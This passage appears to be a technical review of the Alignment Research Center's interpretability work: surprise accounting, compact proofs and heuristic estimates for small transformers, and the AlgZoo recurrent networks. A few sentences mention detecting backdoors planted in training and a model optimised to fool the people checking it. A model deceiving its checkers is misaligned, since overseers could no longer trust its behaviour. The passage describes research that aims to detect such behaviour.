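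The starting figure of 256 bits is even less secure. It treats the outputs for different inputs as independent, but the same gates process every input, so the outputs of a random circuit are strongly related. We can calculate how often a circuit drawn from Hilton's reference class always outputs TRUE. Let p be the probability that, for a pair of corresponding wires in the two halves, at least one is TRUE whatever the input. For the wires that come directly from the inputs, p is 1/2. The next layer has three cases:

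- If both gates are ORs, which happens a quarter of the time, it is enough for one of the two pairs of wires feeding them to have this property. The probability of that is 2p − p².
- If one gate is an AND and the other an OR, which happens half the time, both pairs need it. The probability is p².
- If both gates are ANDs, the property never holds.

On average, each layer changes p to p/2 + p²/4. After three layers, p is about 0.098. The final gate is an OR half the time, so about 4.9% of these circuits always output TRUE, and someone looking for one could find it in about 20 random attempts. An estimator that used this rate would assign the phenomenon only 4.3 bits of surprise without any explanation, so by that accounting the 23-bit explanation is worse than no explanation.

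The 23-bit explanation still has value, because the 4.9% figure doesn't describe how this particular circuit works. But the result depends heavily on what an estimator assumes at the start. Explanations can be compared only if those assumptions are held fixed. Even that isn't enough for the stopping rule, because it compares the total with an outside quantity, the amount of optimisation. A better explanation may still exist when the two match, as they do here at 23 bits.

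### Searching by gradient descent

ARC wanted a score partly so that a computer could search for explanations automatically. Its 2024 plan starts with a generic explanation that has adjustable parameters. In the circuit, these would be the labels "same" or "different" on each pair of wires. In a neural network, they might belong to a variational autoencoder, a second network that models the activations as effects of a smaller number of random hidden causes. Gradient descent would adjust the parameters to minimise total surprise. Developers could use the finished explanation to check that the network has a desired property, or for mechanistic anomaly detection.

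ARC expects this search to have to run while the network is training. An explanation has to account for the optimisation that shaped the network, including any backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody planted to change its behaviour. Structure may be much easier to recognise as it appears during training than in the finished weights.

The plan needs a fact to explain. For the circuit, this was that the output is always TRUE, which anyone could check, but nobody can run a large model on every input. A reader of the post suggested starting from a sample, and Hilton agreed that this was the most natural approach. If a model misbehaves less than once in a million random inputs, one could look for the best explanation of that fact and then calculate from it how often the model should misbehave. He thinks the circuit's 23-bit explanation is probably still the best one for the weaker fact that the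 output is TRUE at least 99% of the time, and this explanation shows that the output is always TRUE. Another option is to explain the model's average performance first, and then adjust the explanation to focus on a rare behaviour.

The circuit also shows why the search could be hard. Suppose a program adds one pair of wires to its explanation at a time. A pair at the inputs helps only if the program also adds the three later pairs on the way to the final gate. Describing these four pairs takes 4 bits and saves only about 1.9, so the total gets worse. Even the complete NOT pattern improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit. A program that kept only clear improvements would stop at 107 bits and never reach 23. Gradient descent changes many parameters at once and might do better, but nothing in the scoring method guarantees that.

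A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* made the related criticism that surprise accounting does not tell researchers how to find better assumptions about which parts of a system are independent. The commenter thought it would be a useful way to measure explanations once researchers had those assumptions.

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that any score would direct the search to the right facts. Matolcsi imagines a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has learned no theory connecting the two. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would seem better by most measures. A search that favored such explanations could use any amount of computing power rediscovering physics that the model never learned, and run out before it found any deception.

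ARC's plan has since changed. In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, a researcher who had returned to ARC described a single explanation for the whole model, about as large as the model, which the search would build up during training. It would have to help with typical questions about the model instead of one chosen fact. The explanation would leave out unimportant details, and an estimator would handle those by spending more computing time on each question. The researcher argued that this removes the need to decide in advance which behaviours deserve an explanation, but conceded that the change makes the earlier steps of the programme more ambitious.

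ARC has built only parts of this. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) shows that gradient descent can train a network using an estimate calculated from weights instead of sampled inputs. In the demonstration, which ARC calls mechanistic distillation, one network learns to imitate another of a different width. It works, but no better than ordinary training. It also minimises an estimate of the difference between the two networks' outputs, not the total surprise of an explanation. ARC now mostly judges its estimates by comparing their accuracy with that of sampling, given the same amount of compute.

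The method behind that demonstration relies on networks with random weights. For trained networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects to need an explanation, which it calls advice, that a program updates after each step of gradient descent. It has not yet built such a program. ARC's Mike Winer suspects that the best form for advice is some compressed description of the network, but writes that ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into advice. He thinks good toy examples would be very valuable, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

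## A transformer that finds the largest number: proof against heuristic estimate

Researchers have tried both a proof and a heuristic estimate on the same kind of small trained network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues wrote the proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), with funding from ARC. Gabriel Wu built the estimator while visiting ARC and described it in *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024).

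The network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut down to a single layer with one attention head. It takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. It represents each number as a list of 32 values and has 8,320 weights in total. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points. They trained each one on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. On average, the networks give the right answer on 99.92% of all inputs.

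The attention head gives each number in the sequence a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The score depends almost entirely on how large the number is. It rises by about 1.24 each time the number goes up by 1, and because softmax is exponential, each such step multiplies the weight by about 3.5. If the two largest numbers are 50 and 47, then 50 gets about 41 times as much weight as 47. The head adds up the weighted contributions of all four numbers, and each number mainly raises the output score for itself. The network's answer is the number with the highest output score, which is therefore nearly always the largest number in the sequence.

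A few details don't fit this description. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of random sequences have such a small maximum. The order of the numbers and a direct path from the last number to the output also have slight effects. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of order on the attention scores, average accuracy hardly changed.

### Long proofs and short ones

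Each proof shows that a network is right on at least a certain share of inputs. It combines a calculation on the network's weights with a theorem that, for any network of this design, the result never exceeds the true accuracy. The record of the calculation takes up nearly all of the proof's length, so Gross and colleagues measure length by the number of arithmetic operations.

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. Sequences of four numbers were the longest for which this was feasible.

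The cubic proof uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average. Take the sequence 12, 50, 31, 8. A mixture of 12 and 31 can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone. So the proof considers all sequences that end in 8, have 50 as their maximum and contain at most one other value, either 12 or 31. If the network outputs 50 on all of these, it must also output 50 on the original sequence. The proof needs to check only combinations of three values, so the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of possible values, which gives the proof its name. Most of what it needs is looked up in tables computed in advance. It takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and certifies an average accuracy of 95.3%. The missing 4.6 percentage points are inputs that the network gets right, but for which one of the simpler sequences fails or might fail in the worst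 possible order.

The other 100 of the 102 strategies avoid checking every combination of three values. Small numbers get so little attention that their exact values hardly matter, so these proofs assume that every number far enough below the maximum does as much damage as the worst of them could. If the second-largest number is too close to the maximum, the proof counts the answer as wrong. This happens for about 7% of sequences in the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely. Some strategies save more work by simplifying the attention scores or the direct path.

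| Proof strategy | Operations | Average accuracy certified |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified direct path | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| Sub-cubic, both simplified | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Sub-cubic, cheapest treatment of attention scores | 2²¹ | 31.6% |
| Sub-cubic, cheapest treatment of both | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

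The last six strategies take about the same amount of computation on such a small network, so nobody would choose those in the bottom rows for practical use. The computation they save would matter only in a larger network, and even there every strategy must fully multiply out the matrices that copy a number to the output. Gross and colleagues could not shorten this step, and they think this is partly because they don't understand how the network copies 64 numbers through only 32 dimensions.

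The shorter proofs use more knowledge of how the network works. Gross and colleagues measure this by counting how many values in each proof still come from enumeration instead of explanation. The count drops from about 2³⁰ for brute force to 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof and 2¹² or 2¹³ for the rest. The proofs that use more understanding also give worse bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to the fact that an explanation compresses the network, and stronger compression loses more detail unless the network fits the explanation perfectly. Among proofs of the same kind, the networks that fit the explanation more closely do tend to get better bounds.

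The cubic proof also works on longer sequences. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks and certified average accuracies of 94.1% for five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty, in under two minutes. For twenty numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training OpenAI's GPT-3.

### How small errors compound

Some of the looseness comes from assuming the worst case for each part of the network separately. Suppose one part adds 10 to the score of a wrong answer when the largest number is odd and subtracts 10 when it is even, while another part does the reverse. The two always cancel, but a proof that bounds them separately has to allow for a total of 20. Gross and colleagues knew which parts varied together, so they could account for some of these shared effects, which raised the sub-cubic bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

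The researchers had less success with errors that have no known structure. The attention scores form a 64 × 64 table, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to. This table is the product of four matrices. Nearly all of it follows one pattern, in which the score rises steadily with the size of the number attended to. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. A short proof can use the main patterns instead of multiplying the matrices in full, but it then has to bound the error from whatever remains in each matrix after those patterns are removed.

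In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, these remainders change the difference between two scores in a row by at most 1.85. The score rises by about 7 on the same scale from one number to the next, so the error is harmless. But calculating 1.85 requires multiplying all four matrices together, which the proof is meant to avoid. The best bound they found without that multiplication was 5.67. A method that needs less computation, working through the matrices one at a time, gives 97, as much as the score rises over 14 numbers. Multiplying together a standard measure of each matrix's overall size gives 2,732, about six times the difference in score between 0 and 63.

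We can see why the bounds grow so quickly in a simplified example. Suppose every entry in the four remainders is either +0.1 or −0.1, with independent random signs, and each multiplication adds up 32 products, as it does in this network. An entry in the product of two matrices is then a sum of 32 terms, each +0.01 or −0.01. As in the earlier example of 10,000 stray contributions, the worst case is that all the signs agree, while random signs mostly cancel. Further multiplications increase the number of terms:

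| Matrices multiplied | Terms in each entry | Size of each term | Worst case | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.057 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.001 | 1.02 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 32,768 | 0.0001 | 3.28 | 0.018 |

With four matrices, the worst case is 181 times the typical size, and each further matrix would multiply this ratio by about 5.7 (the square root of 32). In this example, the typical error shrinks as the bound grows.

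The remainders in the real network look much like random noise. When Gross and colleagues replaced their entries with random values of the same typical size, the largest change in score differences averaged 1.31. This is 29% below the true figure of 1.85, but much closer to it than the best bound is. The shortfall is about four standard deviations, so the remainders must contain some structure. The errors are larger for larger numbers. Gross and colleagues suspect this is because a large maximum tends to exceed the second-largest number by more, so a little noise matters less there.

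They suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why errors don't compound across the layers of a network. If so, better interpretability would not fix the proofs. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with heuristic guarantees about the typical case.

### Estimating the errors instead

Gabriel Wu did this for a version of the network that takes ten different numbers. The estimator calculates the average probability that the network gives to the right answer. It considers each possible maximum in turn:

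1. It works out how the attention scores are distributed, both for the maximum and for a randomly chosen smaller number.
2. It combines these scores into attention weights, treating the scores as independent.
3. It adds up the contributions to each output score, again treating them as independent.
4. It converts the output scores into a probability for the right answer.

The estimator stores each distribution as ten averages, one for each tenth of its values from lowest to highest. It takes about three seconds to run. According to the Alignment Research Center, it roughly follows the analysis in the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. The cubic proof has to check whether any combination of smaller numbers could change the answer, while the estimator calculates how much those numbers typically affect it.

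For a thoroughly trained network, the heuristic estimate was 0.99992 and the true value was 0.99990. The cubic proof certifies only 91.4% accuracy for networks with ten inputs, although their actual accuracy averages 99.88%. The estimate and the proof are only roughly comparable, because the proof covers sequences with repeated numbers and counts how often the network's top answer is right.

A network this accurate is an easy test, because someone who knew only that the head picks out the largest number could guess 100% accuracy and be off by just 0.01 percentage points. To make the test harder, Wu added random noise to every weight and compared the estimated accuracy with the measured accuracy for 100 of these noisy networks. The estimates followed the measured values but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Storing each distribution in more than ten values consistently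 lowered the estimates.

The true values came from running each network on 10,000 random inputs. A sample of that size typically gives the average to within half a percentage point, so the estimator was less accurate than testing the network. The estimator's advantage is that it derives the answer from the weights, so it gives a reason for the network's success.

However, the heuristic estimate comes with no guarantee or margin of error. The estimator tended to overestimate accuracy, which is more dangerous for anyone relying on it than underestimating. A proven lower bound may be too low to be useful, but it can't exceed the true accuracy. If a developer needed at least 90% accuracy, a proven lower bound of 91.4% would show that the model met the requirement, but an estimate of 92% would not.

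At least one of the independence assumptions is false. The size of a smaller number affects both how much attention it gets and what it contributes to the output scores, but the estimator treats the two as unrelated. This may explain part of the overestimate. Someone could check this by adding the missing connection and rerunning the estimator.

Wu also strongly suspects that the explanation contains more surprise than the number of weights allows, and so would fail the stopping rule of surprise accounting. The estimator does not yet apply to a single input either, which mechanistic anomaly detection would require.

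The proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers round. Gross and colleagues left this difference to future work and expect existing methods to handle it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024), however, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that conclusions that ignore rounding are irrelevant to real models, and that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools.

### Later proofs for arithmetic networks

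Two later projects applied compact proofs to networks that do arithmetic. These networks contain an ordinary layer of neurons, which the network that finds a maximum lacks.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers knew the inputs and outputs of the 512-neuron layer, but not how it produced the result. Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral, the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes something like a narrow rectangle, and together these roughly fill the area. This allowed them to bound the layer's error without trying every input.

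In Yip and colleagues' main example, the neurons handle four separate wave frequencies. The approximation's actual error is between 3% and 5%, depending on the frequency, but the proven bounds are between 48% and 70%. Any bound below 100% counts as informative, but these are 11 to 16 times too high. The gap again comes from errors that cancel. Where the rectangles are too crowded in one place and too sparse beside it, the excess and the shortfall partly offset each other, and Yip and colleagues know no efficient way to calculate by how much. They trained 151 networks in all, and the median bound was 40% among those that clearly use this method. These bounds apply only to the output of one layer, so they don't certify how often a network gives the right answer.

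*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) did certify accuracy. Its networks take two rearrangements of five objects and work out the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. The proof first constructs an idealised network that follows the proposed explanation exactly. This network is so symmetrical that running it once gives the margin by which the right answer beats every wrong one on all inputs. The proof then bounds how far the real network can differ from the ideal one. Wherever this difference is smaller than the margin, the real network must be right too.

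The average certified accuracy over 100 trained networks was 50.4%, but about half the networks got a bound near 100% and the other half got 0%. Wilson Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks actually departed from the explanation. For the 55% of networks without such a departure, the average bound was 91.7%. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force.

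The gap between proven and true accuracy nearly closed for about half of these networks but remained wide for modular addition. The good results depend on a margin larger than the worst-case error. I don't expect this to carry over easily to deep networks, because the networks here have only one hidden layer, so their errors have little chance to compound. The threefold reduction over brute force is also small compared with the factor of four million for the cubic proof.

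Compact proofs may be more useful for testing explanations than for guaranteeing safety. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats them as a way to judge any account of a network's mechanism, whatever method produced it. Wilson Wu and colleagues used one to test an earlier explanation of the kind of network they studied. Other researchers had tested that explanation by altering the network's activations, and the results seemed consistent with it, but the same tests gave similar results on a network for which the explanation could not be right. When Wu and colleagues turned the explanation into a proof, the lower bound on accuracy was 0% for every network. They caution that a poor bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, since the proof's writer may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

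Work in 2026 has moved towards larger models by proving less or by looking for ways to automate the proofs. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify facts about a transformer's attention, such as which positions receive the most, but only for inputs within a limited distance of a given one. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing each proof by hand as the main obstacle for larger models. It proposes deriving proofs from a crosscoder, a second network that learns to break down the first network's activations into simpler features, but no one has yet written a formal proof of this kind.

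## Recurrent networks that find the second-largest number

Researchers have a good account of how the 8,320-weight transformer finds the largest number, but nobody has a comparable account of a 432-weight network that finds the second-largest. This smaller network comes from *AlgZoo*, a set of test cases that ARC released in January 2026 for people trying to understand networks completely. The networks in *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 weights and fall into four families, each for a different simple task. Some are transformers, and others are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time.

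ARC thinks the field has put too much effort into partly understanding enormously complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Language models can easily do *AlgZoo*'s tasks, so ARC considers fully understanding *AlgZoo*'s networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model.

The family that ARC has studied longest consists of recurrent networks that output the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. A network in this family has k neurons and reads n numbers, x₀ to xₙ₋₁. It keeps a list of k activations, called its state, which starts at zero and changes with each number:

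h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(B hₜ + A xₜ), for t = 0, …, n − 1

scores = C hₙ

Here hₜ is the state after t numbers, and ReLU is a function that replaces negative values with zero. The k weights in A multiply the new number, and the k × k weights in B feed the old state into the new one. The network uses the same A and B at every step. At the end, the n × k weights in C turn the state into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer. ARC measures accuracy on random numbers from a standard normal distribution, which has average 0 and variance 1. It has analysed three of these networks:

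| Neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% |

### Two tests of an explanation

ARC now holds that explaining a trained network amounts to making a mechanistic estimate of its performance. Such an estimate is deduced from the network's weights and structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. "Mechanistic estimate" means almost the same as "heuristic explanation", but refers more to the resulting number than to the argument behind it. The estimate can be very crude. If we know only that a network chooses among ten positions, we can estimate its accuracy at 10%.

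ARC judges these estimates by surprise accounting, which it uses to decide whether a network counts as fully understood. It also compares their mean squared error with that of sampling for a given amount of compute.

Sampling is hard to beat on a small network. If the true accuracy is p, testing the network on N random sequences estimates p with a mean squared error of p(1 − p)/N. For the 432-weight network, the typical error (the square root of this) is about 2.1 percentage points with 100 sequences and 0.21 points with 10,000. One run takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications, so a mechanistic estimator that uses 300,000, enough for about 100 runs, has to come within about two points of the true accuracy to match sampling.

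An estimate for a single network could be that close by luck, so the error has to be an average over many networks. Training the same design again from different random starting points is the better way to get them, but adding noise to the weights of one network, a method Gabriel Wu also used for the transformer, takes less compute.

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that some mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling, given a suitable description of the network's structure. ARC generally considers matching sampling an easier goal than full understanding, but would still consider achieving it on most of the larger *AlgZoo* networks a major research breakthrough.

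### The ten-weight network

When there are only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one, so the network has to pick its position. It fails about once in 13,000 attempts. ARC's explanation starts by rescaling the two neurons so that their input weights are +1 and −1, which does not change the network's behaviour.

If the first number, x₀, is positive, the state becomes (x₀, 0), because the second neuron receives −x₀ and ReLU replaces this with zero. If x₀ is negative, the state becomes (0, −x₀). The trained weights in B then have this pattern:

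- Neuron 1 receives −a times its own old value and +b times that of neuron 2.
- Neuron 2 receives +c times the old value of neuron 1 and −d times its own.
- a and d lie between 0 and 1, while b and c are at least 1.

If x₀ is positive, then after the network reads the second number, x₁, neuron 1 equals ReLU(x₁ − ax₀) and neuron 2 equals ReLU(cx₀ − x₁). If x₀ is negative, they equal ReLU(x₁ − bx₀) and ReLU(dx₀ − x₁).

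Let Δ be the score for the second position minus the score for the first. The signs of the weights in C make Δ equal to Q times neuron 2 minus P times neuron 1, where P and Q are positive. The network is right if Δ is positive whenever x₀ is the larger number and negative whenever x₁ is. Each neuron is either active or zero, which divides the plane of possible inputs into six wedges. Within each wedge, Δ is a simple linear formula:

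| First number | Second number | Active neurons | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | x₁ < ax₀ | 2 | Q(cx₀ − x₁) |
| Positive | ax₀ < x₁ < cx₀ | 1 and 2 | (Pa + Qc)x₀ − (P + Q)x₁ |
| Positive | x₁ > cx₀ | 1 | P(ax₀ − x₁) |
| Negative | x₁ < bx₀ | 2 | Q(dx₀ − x₁) |
| Negative | bx₀ < x₁ < dx₀ | 1 and 2 | (Pb + Qd)x₀ − (P + Q)x₁ |
| Negative | x₁ > dx₀ | 1 | P(bx₀ − x₁) |

The network is right wherever only one neuron is active. In the top row, for example, x₁ is less than ax₀ and a is at most 1, so x₁ is the smaller number and Δ is correctly positive.

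Mistakes can happen only in the two wedges where both neurons are active. These wedges contain the diagonal x₀ = x₁, where the right answer switches. In each wedge, Δ changes sign on a slightly different line, with slope (Pa + Qc)/(P + Q) for positive x₀ and (Pb + Qd)/(P + Q) for negative x₀. After training, both slopes are within about 1/2,048 of 1.

We can turn this into an error rate. A line with a slope of 1 + 1/2,048 makes an angle of about 1/4,096 radians with the diagonal. The network is wrong on inputs that fall between the two lines, in a sliver on each side of the origin. Together the slivers cover 1/2,048 of a radian, out of 2π for the full circle. Normally distributed inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the estimated error rate is 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

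The estimate takes a handful of arithmetic operations. Sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision, because only about one in 13,000 random inputs produces a mistake.

For surprise accounting, ARC counts the bits as follows:

- Checking the signs of all ten weights takes 10 bits, and checking whether each of a, b, c and d is above or below 1 takes another 4, for a total of 14.
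- In each of the four wedges with one active neuron, checking which of x₀ and x₁ has the larger coefficient takes 1 bit, for a total of 4.
- In each of the two wedges with both neurons active, finding that the coefficients agree to one part in 2¹¹ takes 11 bits, for a total of 22.

The sum is 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains because the calculation is nearly exact.

By ARC's rules, this count is slightly too high. With one neuron active, the ratio of the two coefficients is a, b, c or d, and the explanation already includes whether each of these is above or below 1. The four comparisons follow from that, so they should add no bits, which leaves 36. The four weights in C also matter only through P and Q, so two sign checks would be enough instead of four, which would bring the total to 34 bits.

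The conclusion that the network is fully understood doesn't depend on those few bits, because the only firm limit on the optimisation is the 320 bits in ten 32-bit weights. ARC argues that training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal, so that the 22 bits correspond to real optimisation. The geometry supports this, because if both slopes were off by 10%, the network would be wrong about 1.6% of the time, roughly 200 times as often as it is.

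The explanation also shows how to build a better network by hand. If a, b, c and d are all exactly 1 and P equals Q, then Δ is a multiple of x₀ − x₁ everywhere, and the network never makes a mistake.

### Where checking every region fails

This analysis was close to brute force, since it went through the linear regions one at a time. Two neurons over two steps make four on-off switches with 16 possible settings, of which only six occur. Sixteen neurons over ten steps make 160 switches with 2¹⁶⁰ possible settings. Only a small share of these may occur, but the number of regions still grows exponentially with the number of steps, which is the depth of a recurrent network.

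As the number of regions grows, an explanation that checks each one soon contains more surprise than the weights could account for. If 432 weights take 32 bits each, they hold 13,824 bits, and an explanation that uses just one bit per region exceeds that total once there are more than about 14,000 regions. Checking that many regions would also take far more compute than sampling.

Even the network with 32 weights is deep enough that ARC did not consider a pure brute-force explanation adequate, so ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The handmade two-number network illustrates this with an exact symmetry. Negating both inputs swaps the activations of its two neurons and reverses the sign of Δ, so checking the inputs with positive x₀ also covers those with negative x₀. With three numbers, the second-largest is also the second-smallest, so negating all of them leaves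 the right answer unchanged, and a trained network may have learned some version of this symmetry.

Trained weights follow symmetries only roughly, so an estimate that relies on one is less exact, though it saves computation and bits of surprise. Jacob Hilton made two mechanistic estimates for the 32-weight network, using different symmetries and different amounts of compute. The method was roughly as efficient as sampling when averaged over noisy copies of the network. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is about the ten-weight network. It also built an improved version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the trained one.

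The next network that ARC spent substantial effort on is more than 13 times as large, so it is hard to tell at what size the method stops working, or whether the longer sequence matters more than the extra neurons.

### Five neurons out of sixteen

For the 432-weight network, ARC stopped checking regions and looked for neurons with recognisable jobs. After rescaling, five of the 16 neurons have incoming weights that are nearly all close to +1, −1 or 0. If we round these weights, each new number x updates the five neurons according to these rules, where the values on the right are those from before the network read x:

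- Neuron 2 becomes ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4).
- Neuron 4 becomes ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4).
- Neuron 6 becomes ReLU(neuron 2 − x).
- Neuron 7 becomes ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 − x).
- Neuron 1 becomes ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 + neuron 6 − neuron 7 − x).

Neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. Suppose their sum is s. When the next number, x, arrives, neuron 2 takes the value s, and neuron 4 takes the value ReLU(x − s), which is the amount by which x exceeds s, or zero if it doesn't. Their new sum is the larger of s and x. Since the state starts at zero, the sum after each step is the maximum of zero and all the numbers so far. The zero matters only if every number so far is negative, which is true of about one in 1,000 complete sequences of ten.

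The other three neurons use this running maximum. Here is what happens when the network reads 0.5, 1.2, −0.3 and 0.9:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Neuron 7 holds the running maximum minus the latest number. In the last row this is 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves the previous number out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. In the last row, neuron 1 leaves out 1.2, so the maximum is 0.9, and subtracting the latest number gives 0.

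ARC calls the maximum of all the numbers except one a leave-one-out maximum. These are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and then the second-largest takes its place. After the trained network reads ten numbers, its neuron 2 holds the maximum without the last number, and neurons 6 and 1 hold the maximums without each of the two numbers before it. ARC extended the pattern to all ten positions in a handmade network, which finds the second-largest number 99% of the time. But the handmade network needs 22 neurons, and the trained one has only 16.

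### What stays unexplained

ARC's rules for the five neurons treat 15 of the 85 weights leading into them as +1 or −1 and the other 70 as zero. The small values that this rounding discards are an example of the long tail on a small scale. They feed back into the state at each of the ten steps, and the errors build up from one neuron to the next. Neuron 1, for example, relies on four other neurons whose formulas are themselves approximate. ARC has not estimated the combined effect, but says that it becomes more significant for more complex neurons.

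Another 187 weights lead into the remaining 11 neurons. Most of these neurons are more densely connected, so rounding their weights does not produce a simple rule. The 160 weights in C, which turn the final state into ten scores, also lack an explanation.

The handmade network shows one way to do the task, but it does not fill these gaps, because ARC cannot match most of the trained network's neurons with neurons in the handmade one. The trained network has 16 neurons and the handmade one has 22, so the trained network cannot have a separate neuron for everything the handmade one computes. This may cause some of the difficulty, in which case a larger network trained on the same task could be easier to understand.

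Most importantly, the explanation does not yet give an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. An account of five neurons cannot explain why the network is right on 95.3% of sequences rather than 90% or 99%. ARC expects that a successful estimate would have to combine this kind of feature analysis with the symmetries and region-checking that worked on the smaller networks, and that most of the process would have to be automated.

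### What outside readers found

ARC challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic estimate of the 432-weight network's accuracy that matches sampling's mean squared error for the same compute. Two readers described their attempts in comments on the LessWrong version of the post.

One reader studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. The signals they receive from the previous state are close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest one appeared. This formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation in the signals, though closer to 95% for some subsets. The reader called the analysis far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards, because it only partly shows how the network's weights produce this behaviour. It also leaves out ten other neurons and how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

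Martin Keane examined the network as a whole and found that disabling almost any neuron reduced its accuracy dramatically. The network therefore needs nearly all of the 11 neurons that ARC left unexplained, and an explanation that omits them misses a large part of the main mechanism.

Keane also found that the network is right 100% of the time if every number except the largest two is set to zero, so its mistakes on ordinary sequences must come from interference by the other eight numbers. The mechanism is also easier to see with only two numbers to follow. The state moves along a spiral with each step, and the weights in C convert its angle into a position.

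The main spiral looks the same whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest, so the network needs something else to choose between the two positions. Keane found a second signal, about a quarter as strong, that raises one position's score and lowers the other's. This signal changes sign when the two numbers swap places.

### Why a description is not an estimate

Another commenter asked Keane to turn this argument into a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, and pointed out that Keane would have to deduce the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The 99.2% fit also comes from observation, by running the network on sequences and measuring how well a formula matches, so applying it to other sequences assumes that they resemble the ones tested.

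Mike Winer, writing about mechanistic estimates for the Alignment Research Center, rules this out even for small parts of a network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, an estimator cannot treat them as correlated in general on that basis. The rule matters for safety because training optimises a model to look good on the inputs that people check, and possibly to fool them.

A mechanistic estimator can still run a program on examples. Winer illustrates this with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and we want the average score. Suppose we factorise 1,000 random numbers and 520 of them score +1. Sampling would then give an average of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator could instead presume that the two scores are equally common and that different numbers' scores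 are independent, so its estimate starts at 0. It would then use each of the 1,000 results only for the number tested, which adds 40 to a sum over a billion numbers and hardly changes the estimate.

Keane then tried to work from the weights. Once the largest number has arrived, the pattern of active neurons is quite stable. While the pattern is fixed, each step is linear, so Keane could multiply the steps together into a single matrix that carries the state to the end of the sequence. Each combination of positions for the two largest numbers has its own matrix. These matrices are simpler than their size suggests. Three directions account for 94–98% of the variation in the output scores when the largest number comes first, and a single direction accounts for 87–93% when the second-largest comes first.

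This is much closer to a mechanistic explanation, but Keane's formula for the final state includes only the two largest numbers. The network makes no mistakes on sequences with just those two numbers, so even a perfect version of the formula would predict an accuracy of 100%. That is 4.7 percentage points too high, and testing the network on about 20 random sequences typically gives an error that small. To do better, the estimate has to include the disturbance from the other eight numbers, perhaps by treating it as random noise of a size calculated from the weights. Keane did not do this, and was unsure whether the analysis met the brief.

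### A challenge that remains open

No one, human or AI, had published a solution to ARC's challenge by early December 2026. ARC has since worked mainly on random networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) launched a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes, but the contest is for estimates of networks with random weights, not trained ones.

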